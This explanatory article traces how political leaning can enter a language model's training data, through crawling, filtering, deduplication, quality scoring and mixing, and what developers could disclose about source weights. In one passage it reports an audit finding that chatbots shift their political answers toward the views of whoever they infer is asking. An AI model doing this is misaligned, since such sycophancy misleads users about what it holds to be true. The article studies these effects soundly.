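# Disclosing the Ideological Leanings of a Language Model's Training Data

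## How text becomes training data, and where a political leaning can enter

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. To train a model, developers gather a collection of documents, called a corpus, most of it from the web, and adjust the model until its predictions fit that writing well. They measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and recent corpora contain trillions of them.

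Some of that writing is political. A document or source has a leaning, meaning its overall place on a left-right scale. It may also take a stance, meaning support for or opposition to a particular policy. The two can differ. For example, a conservative magazine that argues for a higher minimum wage leans right but takes a stance more common on the left. Developers could tell the public how their training text divides by leaning and stance, though most publish very little about it.

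### Why people ask about the data

The question of where a political leaning enters arose from chatbots' answers to political questions. Around the turn of 2024, Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models ten times each, for a total of 2,640 runs. On most of the tests, most of the models scored left of centre. On the Political Compass Test, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.7 on economic questions and −4.2 on social ones. On the Nolan Test, however, most of the same models scored in the centre, so the result depends partly on the choice of test.

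Those models are now outdated. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, ran a newer test for *The Washington Post*. He asked six models more than two dozen policy questions, limited answers to 30 words, and sorted them by hand by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

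OpenAI and Google told the *Post* that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that the test does not resemble ordinary use. Anthropic's objection has some merit, since 30 words leave little room for a second opinion, although Gemini usually included one. One reporter's judgment of left and right is also a weak basis for a score. But the questions came from an earlier study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, who had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

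Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write some 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models mostly landed near the middle of Swedish politics, with Grok the exception. The study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), found that GPT produced mainly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the issues. That made OpenAI's model the most balanced of the six in Sweden, whereas it was the most one-sided in the *Post*'s test. Both results may well be right, because the tasks differed and the middle of Swedish politics need not be the middle of American politics.

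President Trump signed an executive order demanding "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and some Democrats fear that it will push chatbots to the right. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan researcher whom Schaul interviewed, wants companies to be clearer about the values in their systems so that people know what they are using. Because a model learns from text, its training text is an obvious possible source of a political leaning.

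### One article on its way into a model

Suppose a regional newspaper reports that a state legislature has voted to raise the minimum wage, and quotes a union organiser and a restaurant owner. The article's route into a model is easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step and Ai2 released the data.

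**Collection.** A crawler, a program that collects web pages, has to find the article first. Olmo 3's web text comes from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed its staff about how they choose pages. Since 2017 they have relied on a score called harmonic centrality, which measures how closely the rest of the web links to a site. Every other site adds 1 to the score if it links directly to that site, ½ if the shortest path to it takes two links, ⅓ if it takes three, and so on. Common Crawl is more likely to include a site with a higher score, and it collects more of that site's pages.

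That formula doesn't refer to politics, but it favours the much-linked national paper over the regional one, so if the much-linked outlets lean one way, the crawl will too. Site owners also affect what is collected, because Common Crawl complies when a site asks crawlers to stay away. *The New York Times* blocks Common Crawl from most of its pages, and Facebook has long done the same. Whether such refusals tilt the archive depends on which outlets refuse. Common Crawl's engineer told Baack that the archive holds only a very small part of the web, and the staff reject the common description of it as a copy of the internet.

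**Filtering.** Olmo 3 began with 252.6 billion web documents. Ai2 removed pages that were from blocklisted spam and pornography sites, extremely long or short, full of symbols or repeated text, or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Our article would probably pass these filters, but a Spanish-language report of the same vote would not. C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl from Google's parent company, used a cruder rule that dropped every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. The list's compilers were targeting pornography, but Baack notes that the filter also removed harmless pages from gay and transgender communities.

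**Removing duplicates.** Ai2 found that 67 percent of the remaining documents were exact copies. It removed these, then near-copies and repeated passages, and ended with 9.7 billion documents. If 200 newspapers printed a news agency's minimum-wage story, roughly one copy remains, whereas 200 separately written opinion columns would all remain. The step therefore removes more text from the side whose outlets share more copy. It also makes it harder to judge an article's leaning by its outlet. Among near-identical pages, Ai2 kept the one the crawler had visited most recently, so the surviving copy may carry the address of a site that reprinted the story.

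**Scoring for quality.** Next, a classifier, a small program that sorts documents, gives each page a quality score. Developers train it on examples of good text and ordinary web text. Ai2's good examples came from sets of chatbot-style exchanges and from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language, so a page scores well if it reads like a helpful explanation. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) records that the web portion of the older Olmo 2's training data was the top 10 percent of pages by such a score. For The Pile, another public corpus, the classifier's examples of good text were pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, which gives one website's users influence over which pages from the rest of the web score well.

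In a hypothetical example, the classifier is given 1,000 left-leaning documents and 1,000 right-leaning ones. It keeps 12 percent of the left-leaning set and 8 percent of the right-leaning set, only because more of the left-leaning pages are in an explanatory style. That leaves 120 left-leaning documents and 80 right-leaning ones, so the left-to-right ratio rises from 1 to 1.5. Real filters may not do this. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus it examined, but concluded that differences in filtering changed the political content only a little. That would suggest most of the imbalance was already in the web pages collected, although a comparison among corpora that have all been filtered could miss a tilt common to every filter.

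**Mixing.** Ai2 then sorted the web pages into 24 topics, including "Politics", and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers. To choose the proportion of each topic, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures and picked the one predicted to perform best on a set of tests weighted heavily toward science, mathematics and code. This mixture sharply raised the share of science and software pages. Within a topic, pages from the best tier could appear up to seven times, while those from the worst could be left out. The minimum-wage article might therefore appear in the training data several times or not at all, depending on its topic and the quality of its prose.

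The mixture can shift the overall political balance without changing the balance within any topic. If pages about climate policy are classified as science and lean left on average, increasing the share of science adds left-leaning text. In the final mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens, Common Crawl supplied 76.1 percent, academic documents 13.6 percent, and computer code 6.9 percent, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04 percent. Each source's share of training is its source weight, which a list of source names does not include.

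**Pretraining.** The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model works through the mixture and learns to predict each next token. From our article and many others like it, the model learns what tends to follow the words "raising the minimum wage will". The resulting model, called a base model, can argue either side, continuing a union leaflet in the union's voice and a business editorial in the owner's. But if one continuation is much more common in the corpus, the model will give it a higher probability when the prompt offers no hint. Ai2 follows this with a shorter run on 100 billion tokens of selected material, including questions and answers that another company's model wrote from Reddit discussions. Some of the text has therefore been rewritten by a different model with its own tendencies.

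**Post-training** turns the base model into something that answers questions. It uses a much smaller set of texts, made up of example answers to imitate and judgements about which of two answers is better. For the largest of the original Olmo 3 models, it took about nine days, compared with 47 for everything before it. Our newspaper article isn't used directly here, but post-training can still change what the model tells a user about the minimum wage. Raters who prefer a warm tone may end up rewarding the answer that dwells on low-paid workers. When the example answers come from other chatbots, as some of Ai2's do, the model can pick up any political leaning those chatbots have along with their style. Rozado moved models to chosen places on the political spectrum using a modest number of politically slanted examples. After training, companies also write standing instructions that the model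 receives with every conversation, and those can shift its answers again.

### Why answers cannot identify the stage

The leaning of a corpus is thus separate from the leaning of a model's answers. The first is measured by classifying documents, and the second by classifying the model's replies to particular questions. Left-leaning answers could come from a balanced corpus followed by slanted post-training, or from a left-leaning corpus followed by post-training that did not address politics. Gemini's even-handed answers in the *Post*'s test therefore do not show that Google trained it on balanced text.

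The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI, its developer, trained it on the same data as other chatbots or on their outputs, and that Grok's right-leaning answer on transgender rights points to deliberate intervention. Both explanations are plausible, but Schaul's test could not confirm either because it recorded only the chatbots' answers.

A model's answers also change with who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in six models on three instruments, then posed questions as though a conservative Republican were asking. The answers moved to the right, most of all in the models that had started furthest left. Since the corpus is the same whoever asks, test results partly reflect the model's inference about the asker.

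Testing base models, which have not been through post-training, should help show where a lean enters. Rozado tested five and found no clear left lean, which suggests that post-training is responsible. But base models are poor at answering questions. In his tests, 42 percent of their replies were invalid, and on a sample of their replies his automated scoring agreed with his own reading only 56 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for chat models. His follow-up for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), used four methods instead of one. Base models again scored near the centre on orientation tests, but the other three methods, which examined free-form text, showed a mild left lean. Post-training may have added the rest of the lean seen in chat models, or it may have made the models coherent enough for an existing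 lean to show. Rozado acknowledges that incoherent text could be hiding some of the lean in base models.

Separating these possibilities requires examining the data, so the data must be public. Open-data models have training corpora that outsiders can examine. Olmo is the best-known family, and it is still growing. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) announced five more fully open base models on 30 November. Public post-training data helps too. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used Ai2's public post-training data to trace an unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, which would have been impossible with a questionnaire.

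Nearly all direct evidence about political leaning in training data comes from open corpora of this kind, so a claim that the data behind GPT-5.5 or Claude lean left is an inference. It has some support, because companies draw on the same public web, and Common Crawl alone supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens for GPT-3, the 2020 model behind the first ChatGPT. But OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta now run their own crawlers, and their filters and source weights are mostly secret. The inference is therefore much weaker for the mixture a company finally trains on than for the raw web pages.

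## What a developer could reveal, from source lists to the weight of each source

Developers could disclose anything from a one-sentence description of their training text to the full documents. The options below run from least to most detailed.

**Broad categories.** A developer could say that it trained on web pages, books, code and licensed news, perhaps with percentages, which it certainly has on record. A reader would learn very little about ideology from this, because "web pages" covers both union newsletters and business lobbies, though a large share of code leaves less room for political text. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the percentages from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build it by repeatedly merging the most frequent character sequences in a sample of text, so the order of the merges is evidence of what the sample contained. *Data Mixture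 Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate that the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was 33 percent code and 21 percent general web text, and that Claude's was 58 percent code and 13 percent web text. Those models are now old, and a tokenizer's sample may differ from the mixture that the model trains on.

A developer could publish **a list of web domains**, which are site addresses such as nytimes.com. A reader could then check whether a given outlet is included and whether well-known outlets on one side are missing. The list would be enormous. In a 200-billion-token corpus drawn from Common Crawl, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, counted 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and another 14.7 million with fewer. Unless the list included quantities, a blog with one page would look the same as a newspaper with a million. Crawlers normally save each page's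 address, so a developer probably has the list for text it crawled, but perhaps not for collections it bought or downloaded ready-made.

A developer could publish the number of tokens from each domain, which would let a reader add up the text from outlets with a known leaning. The developer may never have counted them, but could do so in one pass through the stored text. The reader still wouldn't know how often each domain's text appeared in training, or how much of a newspaper's total came from non-political articles such as football reports.

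A developer could reveal its filtering rules, since they are code it ran, and it may have recorded their effects too. Ettinger and colleagues list how many documents each of Olmo 3's filters removed, from 2.3 billion for blocklisted addresses to 103.4 billion for length. Rules that don't mention politics can still change how much political text a corpus contains, and what kind. Wettig and colleagues applied two popular quality filters to the same corpus, in which 7.9 percent of the text was about politics. A filter that favours educational pages raised that to 8.5 percent, and one that favours text resembling chatbot exchanges raised it to 12.4 percent. The second filter also cut news articles from 9.0 to 3.9 percent of the corpus and raised the category that includes editorials and essays from 6.6 to 11.0 percent. Training data filtered this way would contain more political text, and probably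 more of it would come from opinion writing. A reader couldn't tell from the rules alone whether that writing leans left or right, because someone would have to run them on text whose leaning is known.

**Source weights.** The software that assembles the training data needs each source's share of training as an input, so a developer has these numbers for whatever groupings it uses. DeepMind published them for Gopher, its 2021 model. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the team tried seven combinations and chose one in which news made up about a tenth of training. But a developer's groupings may not be the ones a reader cares about. Ai2 set Olmo 3's weights by type of source, topic and quality tier, so someone would have to sort the final mixture by web address to calculate the weight of any one newspaper. Weights also don't show what a source argues, and adding reliability scores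 wouldn't help, since they measure accuracy.

A developer could run a classifier that marks each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and publish the totals for each source. These totals would describe the data's ideology most directly, but they are also what developers are least likely to have already. The work is manageable. To sort pages by topic, Wettig and colleagues had large models label about a million pages, then trained a much smaller model to imitate them. Where the best large model was confident of its label, the small one agreed 93.5 percent of the time. Leaning is harder to judge than topic, so a leaning classifier would make more mistakes, and readers who distrusted it could not check its labels without the text.

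If a developer releases the documents themselves, outsiders can produce everything above and dispute one another's methods. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* could label corpora made by others because the documents were available. A developer must have had the documents to train the model, though it may not have kept an exact record of what the model was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues note that even Ai2's release for Olmo 3 is a reconstruction of the data sampled in training. Copyright and trade secrecy are the usual objections to releasing the documents. Even a complete set doesn't reveal which documents led to a particular answer.

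### Calculating a source weight

For each source, the calculation needs the number of tokens left after filtering and the number of passes the model makes through them during training. The number of passes can be less than one if training uses only part of the source.

*Source weight = (tokens after filtering × passes) ÷ (the sum of tokens × passes over all sources)*

OpenAI published both numbers for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The table below gives its figures, along with the share of tokens and the weight that the formula produces.

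| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Passes | Tokens × passes (billions) | Weight by the formula | Weight as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82.2% | 0.44 | 180.4 | 61.7% | 60% |
| WebText2 | 19 | 3.8% | 2.9 | 55.1 | 18.9% | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 | 2.4% | 1.9 | 22.8 | 7.8% | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 | 11.0% | 0.43 | 23.7 | 8.1% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3.4 | 10.2 | 3.5% | 3% |

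Wikipedia made up 0.6 percent of the tokens in the dataset but 3 percent or slightly more of the training, five or six times its natural share. OpenAI deliberately sampled the sources it considered better more often, accepting that this would repeat some of their text. It sampled Common Crawl less often relative to its size, which reduced its share to about 60 percent of training.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The weights add up to 101 percent, which rounding can explain. But WebText2's 19 billion tokens and 2.9 passes give a weight of about 19 percent, and rounding can't explain the difference from the listed 22 percent. Multiplying each source's tokens by its number of passes also gives a total of only 292 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. If the other four rows are right, WebText2 must have supplied about 63 billion, or 21 percent. The mistake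 is therefore probably in WebText2's number of passes, which should be nearer 3.3.

This matters because WebText2 is the most politically interesting row. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes it as the text of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). Reddit users' votes thus selected about a fifth of the text GPT-3 was trained on. A reader who had only the token counts would have put that share at 4 percent, and neither figure shows which way the pages leaned.

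### Olmo 3's mixture

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report how many tokens were available from each source and how many tokens from it were in the final pretraining mixture. Dividing the second number by the first gives the average number of passes over that source.

| Source | Available tokens (billions) | Share of available tokens | Tokens in the mixture (billions) | Average passes | Weight |
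|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 8,140 | 87.4% | 4,510 | 0.55 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 10.4% | 805 | 0.83 | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 | 1.5% | 409 | 3.0 | 6.9% |
| Maths web pages | 34.1 | 0.4% | 152 | 4.5 | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 0.2% | 50.8 | 2.4 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 0.04% | 2.51 | 0.68 | 0.04% |

OpenAI repeated Wikipedia when training GPT-3, whereas Ai2 repeated code and mathematics when training Olmo 3 and didn't use all of Wikipedia even once. GPT-3 was trained on about 10 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Olmo 3 was trained on 2.5 billion, in a mixture 20 times larger than GPT-3's, so Wikipedia's weight in its pretraining is at least 70 times smaller. If Wikipedia has a political slant, it had much more opportunity to affect GPT-3.

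Most of the political text in Olmo 3's training data is presumably listed under Common Crawl, a single entry that combines newspapers, campaign sites and blogs with recipes and product pages. The entry's weight of 76.1 percent is accurate, but it covers all of these together, so it isn't much use to someone asking about ideology.

Splitting the row by topic would help somewhat. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Ai2 developed to choose the weights and gives topic weights for two experimental mixtures, neither of which is Olmo 3's final one. If the researchers had used every source in proportion to its size, web pages about politics would have made up 9.8 percent of training. They made up 3.5 percent of the first mixture and 1.2 percent of the second, while PDFs about politics made up 0.2 percent of the first and 3.9 percent of the second. Yet the two methods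 that produced these mixtures gave almost equal improvements on 52 tests of mathematics, code and question answering. None of those tests measures political balance, so the procedure did not take it into account when setting the amount of political text.

The share of political text also depends on the test used to choose the mixture. When Wettig and colleagues chose topic weights to suit a test of school and professional knowledge, politics made up 9.6 percent of the mixture, compared with 5.5 percent for a test of everyday common sense. The topic label is also only a rough guide to political content, because each page gets just one. An article about policing may fall under "Crime and Law", and one about taxes under "Finance and Business".

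### How one source list can give opposite balances

Developers routinely draw different mixtures from the same sources. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an earlier Ai2 corpus, compares several, including one made only of web pages and one weighted heavily toward reference works. Changing the mixture could also reverse the political balance of the training data. Suppose two developers have the same source data, with equal numbers of tokens from a progressive magazine, a conservative magazine and an encyclopedia.

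| Source | Tokens (billions) | Passes, model A | Weight, model A | Passes, model B | Weight, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive magazine | 2 | 3 | 43% | 1 | 15% |
| Conservative magazine | 3 | 1 | 21% | 2 | 46% |
| Encyclopedia | 5 | 1 | 36% | 1 | 38% |

If the articles are all of similar length, model A is trained on two left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, while model B is trained on three right-leaning articles for every left-leaning one. The two developers could publish identical source lists and token counts, and a reader would wrongly conclude that both models were trained on the same slightly conservative mix of articles.

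The numbers of passes in this example are realistic, since Ai2 let some text appear up to seven times. The reversal is less realistic. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus it covered, and developers weight broad groupings that contain both, which limits how far the balance can move by accident. The example still shows that a source list and token counts can't rule out a tilt.

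### What a weight leaves out

A source weight treats each source as separate and all its tokens as equally important, and neither is quite true.

Source weights don't show how many times a model trained on the same text. If 50 local news sites print the same campaign press release, the model may train on it 50 times, with each copy counted under a different source. Developers remove most duplicates, but not all. To find near-copies, Ettinger and colleagues divided the remaining web documents into 32 parts and searched within each part, so two near-copies in different parts could both survive. Developers also repeat some pages on purpose. A source with an average of one pass may include some pages that the model trained on seven times and others that it never trained on, and the average doesn't show which pages those were.

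Quotation is harder to deal with, because it isn't an error that a developer would want to remove. A conservative columnist may quote three paragraphs of a senator's speech to attack it, and the model learns from the senator's words as well as the columnist's. An outlet's reporting can also reach a model through other sites. *The New York Times* blocks Common Crawl, for example, but other sites quote and summarise its reporting every day. A weight of zero for the *Times* could therefore be accurate for its web pages and still understate how much the model learned from its journalism.

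Text written by other models raises a similar difficulty. About 58 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's second, shorter training run came from collections that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic. Some of these collections are named after Google's Gemini and other outside models. Most of this material is mathematics, code and worked reasoning, where a political leaning is unlikely to show. But 5.9 percent of the tokens are questions and answers based on Reddit discussions, and 3 percent are questions and answers based on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia set contains 3 billion tokens, more than the portion of Wikipedia and Wikibooks used in Olmo 3's pretraining. A table that gives Wikipedia's weight as 0.04 percent omits this set and any leaning of the model that wrote it.

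The stage of training at which a text is used may also matter. Ettinger and colleagues remark that data in the form of tasks, such as question-and-answer pairs, tends to have an outsized effect on test results, so they kept it for the later stages. Developers can also change a source's weight from one stage to the next. Ai2 repeated its Wikipedia data four times in the largest version of Olmo 2's late-stage mixture, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). An informative disclosure would therefore give separate weights for each stage.

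### Tracing an answer back to its sources

The most detailed question a reader could ask is which documents made the model answer as it did. A document's influence on an answer is how much the answer's probability would change if the document were left out of training. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without the document, but that is impractical. Testing a single op-ed's influence on the largest Olmo 3 model would mean repeating a 47-day training run on up to 1,024 GPUs.

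For large groups of documents, researchers can use a method that takes less compute. They train many very small models on different mixtures of documents and use the results to predict a mixture's test score. Ai2 used this method to choose the weight of each source in Olmo 3's training data. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models to study 24 topics, which took about 360 hours in total on one H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU. Researchers could estimate how much each group of sources shifts a model's politics by replacing the test score with a measure of political leaning, such as whether the small model gives a higher probability to the union's or the employer's way of finishing a sentence about the minimum wage. Small models might respond differently from large ones, so researchers would need to check the result on a larger model.

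This method becomes impractical when the groups are small. Chen and colleagues found that the number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of groups, and they used about three models per group. Treating each of the 18,500 larger domains in the corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied as its own group would require about 55,000 models and 39,000 GPU-hours. A large company could afford that, but a single site would make up so little of each mixture that its effect would probably be indistinguishable from noise. Sorting outlets into a few dozen groups by type and leaning would work better.

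Researchers estimate the effect of an individual document with an approximation called an influence function. Training makes small adjustments to a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and each document pushes those numbers in a certain direction. Researchers can also calculate which direction would make a particular answer more likely, such as that a higher minimum wage costs jobs. A document gets a positive score if it pushes the parameters in that direction and a negative score if it pushes them the opposite way. Researchers then correct the score because some changes to the parameters affect the model's predictions much more than others. Ruis and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to find the pretraining documents that mattered for factual knowledge and for mathematical reasoning.

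The method requires a lot of computation because researchers must calculate every document's push, which is nearly the same work as training on it. Ettinger and colleagues report that each GPU processed about 7,700 tokens a second when they trained the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters. At that speed, one pass over the 5.93-trillion-token mixture would take about 214,000 GPU-hours, or 17 days on 512 GPUs. Researchers can score many answers in the same pass, which reduces the computation per answer. The exact correction is impractical because it requires a table with an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 49 billion billion entries for a model of that size, so researchers use simplified versions. They can also save work by scoring only a sample of the documents, or only those that a text search finds relevant, but they may then miss documents that matter for less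 obvious reasons.

Post-training data is far easier to study this way. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports that Olmo 3's set of example answers is 3 gigabytes, while the pretraining mixture is 4.05 terabytes, so scoring all the example answers would take less than a thousandth of the computation. For a closed model, only the developer could do any of this, because it requires both the documents and the parameters. The developer could publish the findings without releasing either.

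Each score would apply to only one wording of one answer, and an article against raising the minimum wage may make an answer in favour more likely if it quotes a union organiser at length. A model's general lean probably comes from more than a handful of documents. If it comes from millions, each with a tiny effect, a list of the ten most influential would explain little, and the weights of whole groups of sources would be more informative.

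## Scoring sources for reliability without scoring their politics

A source's weight shows how much of the training text it supplied, but not whether the developer considered it accurate. One proposal would have developers publish a reliability score for each source, rating how accurate or trustworthy they consider it. Readers could then check whether a developer trusts progressive magazines more than conservative ones, or academic journals more than newspapers.

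Most developers probably don't score their sources for reliability. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the model by the same calculation whether a sentence comes from an encyclopedia or a gossip site. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight kinds, none of which rates each source's accuracy. The nearest equivalents are yes-or-no choices about sources. For instance, BERT's developers used only Wikipedia and a collection of books, and Falcon's developers blocked a list of websites. The survey looked for filters against harmful text, so it could have missed a reliability score with another purpose. It also found no account of harmful-text filtering for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-2. Some developers could therefore have a secret reliability score, though there is no evidence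 of one.

People who ask how far a developer trusts a source could mean any of three things. The first is an explicit score that the developer might give each source and use in training, which it could publish as a table. The second is the score a quality filter gives every page, which measures something other than accuracy. The developer could publish the average for each site. The third is how believable the model treats each source as being, since it may learn to favor some over others. These judgements are not stored as a list, so the developer could only test for them and publish the results.

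### Scoring a site by its facts

Google researchers developed a method for web search that scores the accuracy of millions of websites. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) defines a site's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. The method has five steps.

1. Sixteen programs called extractors pull simple facts out of web pages. Each fact has a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".
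2. Every site starts with the same assumed accuracy, such as 0.8.
3. For each fact, the method calculates how probable each value is, given which sites state it and how accurate those sites are.
4. Each site's new accuracy is the average probability of the facts it states.
5. The method repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 assumes that a site with accuracy *A* states the true value with probability *A*, and any one of *n* false values with probability (1 − *A*) ÷ *n*. Suppose four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan, each page has an accuracy of 0.8, and there are ten possible wrong answers. Each page is 40 times more likely to state the true value than a particular false one (0.8 against 0.02). The two pages that say Kenyan cancel out two that say American, leaving odds of 40 × 40, or 1,600 to 1, that he is American. If one of the pages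 that say Kenyan also states nine facts that are almost certainly right, its accuracy in step 4 comes to about 0.9.

The programs that extract facts from web pages make far more mistakes than the pages do, so Dong and colleagues' method estimates whether a page really states a fact before counting it against the page. They applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and got usable scores for 5.6 million of 26 million websites. The scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 fell in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank. This matters for training data because Common Crawl chooses sites partly by their links, and these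 results suggest that links are a poor guide to accuracy.

The method covers only simple facts about properties on a fixed list, such as nationality or date of birth. It doesn't cover claims like "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment", so a newspaper's score would depend on whether it gets birthplaces, dates and job titles right. That is mostly an advantage for someone worried about political bias, because nobody at Google has to settle a political dispute to score a newspaper. But the score is also little help in judging the claims that the left and right argue over.

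The calculation also assumes that sites report facts independently. If 50 sites copy one mistaken report, it counts the mistake 50 times and may lower the score of a site that got the fact right. Dong and colleagues noted that nobody could yet detect copying across billions of pages. They could set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a public database of facts, which makes the result depend less on majority opinion and more on whoever compiled the database.

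### Scoring a source by its credentials

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, propose a score for use in training itself. It multiplies four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

*w = q × v × r × T*

The first factor, *q*, measures consistency. A training example scores well if it pushes the model's parameters in much the same direction as the examples most like it. Verification, *v*, depends on who has checked the data. Zahn and colleagues suggest 0.80–0.90 for a peer-reviewed publication, 0.20–0.30 for something only its author vouches for, and 0.05–0.10 for a retracted paper. Reputation, *r*, reflects the contributor's track record and ranges from 0.10–0.30 for a history of poor work to 0.90–0.95 for the best contributors in a field. Recency, *T*, shrinks with age at a rate that depends on the subject. After a year, a news story keeps about 61 percent of its value, while a result in an established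 science keeps 99 percent.

An economist's peer-reviewed paper on the minimum wage might have *v* = 0.85 and *r* = 0.9, while a new contributor's unverified account of how a wage increase affected a restaurant might have *v* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.4. If consistency and recency are equal, the paper's weight is 0.765 and the account's is 0.1, so the paper counts more than seven times as much. A developer could publish explicit scores like these in full, along with the rules behind them.

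However, it would not be politically neutral. Peer review favours whichever side publishes more of its arguments in journals. The consistency factor could also penalise minority opinions, because an argument that is rare in the corpus may push the model in an unusual direction. If a corpus contained many more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, the right-leaning ones might look like errors. Zahn and colleagues did not test for this because their data contained no political text.

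Zahn and colleagues experimented on small collections of tables and images. They corrupted some of the labels, invented trust scores that partly predicted which labels were wrong, and trained small classifiers on the examples with the highest weights. On a set of 178 wines, consistency alone gave an error rate of 12.4 percent, and adding verification and reputation cut it to 4.6 percent. They claim error reductions of 33 to 72 percent across five datasets, but the reductions on the two largest were only 16 and 2 percent. On the largest, which had 32,561 records, the error rate fell from 17.7 to 17.3 percent. This is weak evidence that the method would improve a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

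On the wine data, multiplying the consistency score by verification and reputation scores helped only if those two scores had a correlation of about 0.5 or more with the true quality of the data. When they were random, the error rate was 85 percent higher than with consistency alone. Zahn and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the signals instead of multiplying them, but even the average did 13.6 percent worse than consistency alone when some bad contributors had faked good credentials. A variant that ignores credentials when they disagree with the consistency scores avoided this loss. Publishing the scoring rules would presumably make such faking easier, and poor scores could make a developer's model less accurate as well as less balanced.

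### Trust that a model learns for itself

A model can treat sources differently even if developers don't score them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", in front of its text for the first 90 percent of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

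The model seemed to learn how content differs between sites. It scored 54.7 percent on a test of everyday knowledge with no address in the prompt, 60.9 percent with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A developer could run the same test with the addresses of news outlets and publish the change in accuracy for each one.

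That number would be hard to interpret as trust. Gao and colleagues also used made-up addresses, such as "factquizmaster.com", and these raised the average score too, although no such site could have earned a reputation in training. The model was probably responding to the kind of text that the name suggests. After replacing the addresses with meaningless codes during training, the researchers concluded that the address helps mainly by grouping documents from the same source, which is different from rating them. The method can also make models worse at recognizing the kind of text when the prompt is short, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in tests on artificial languages.

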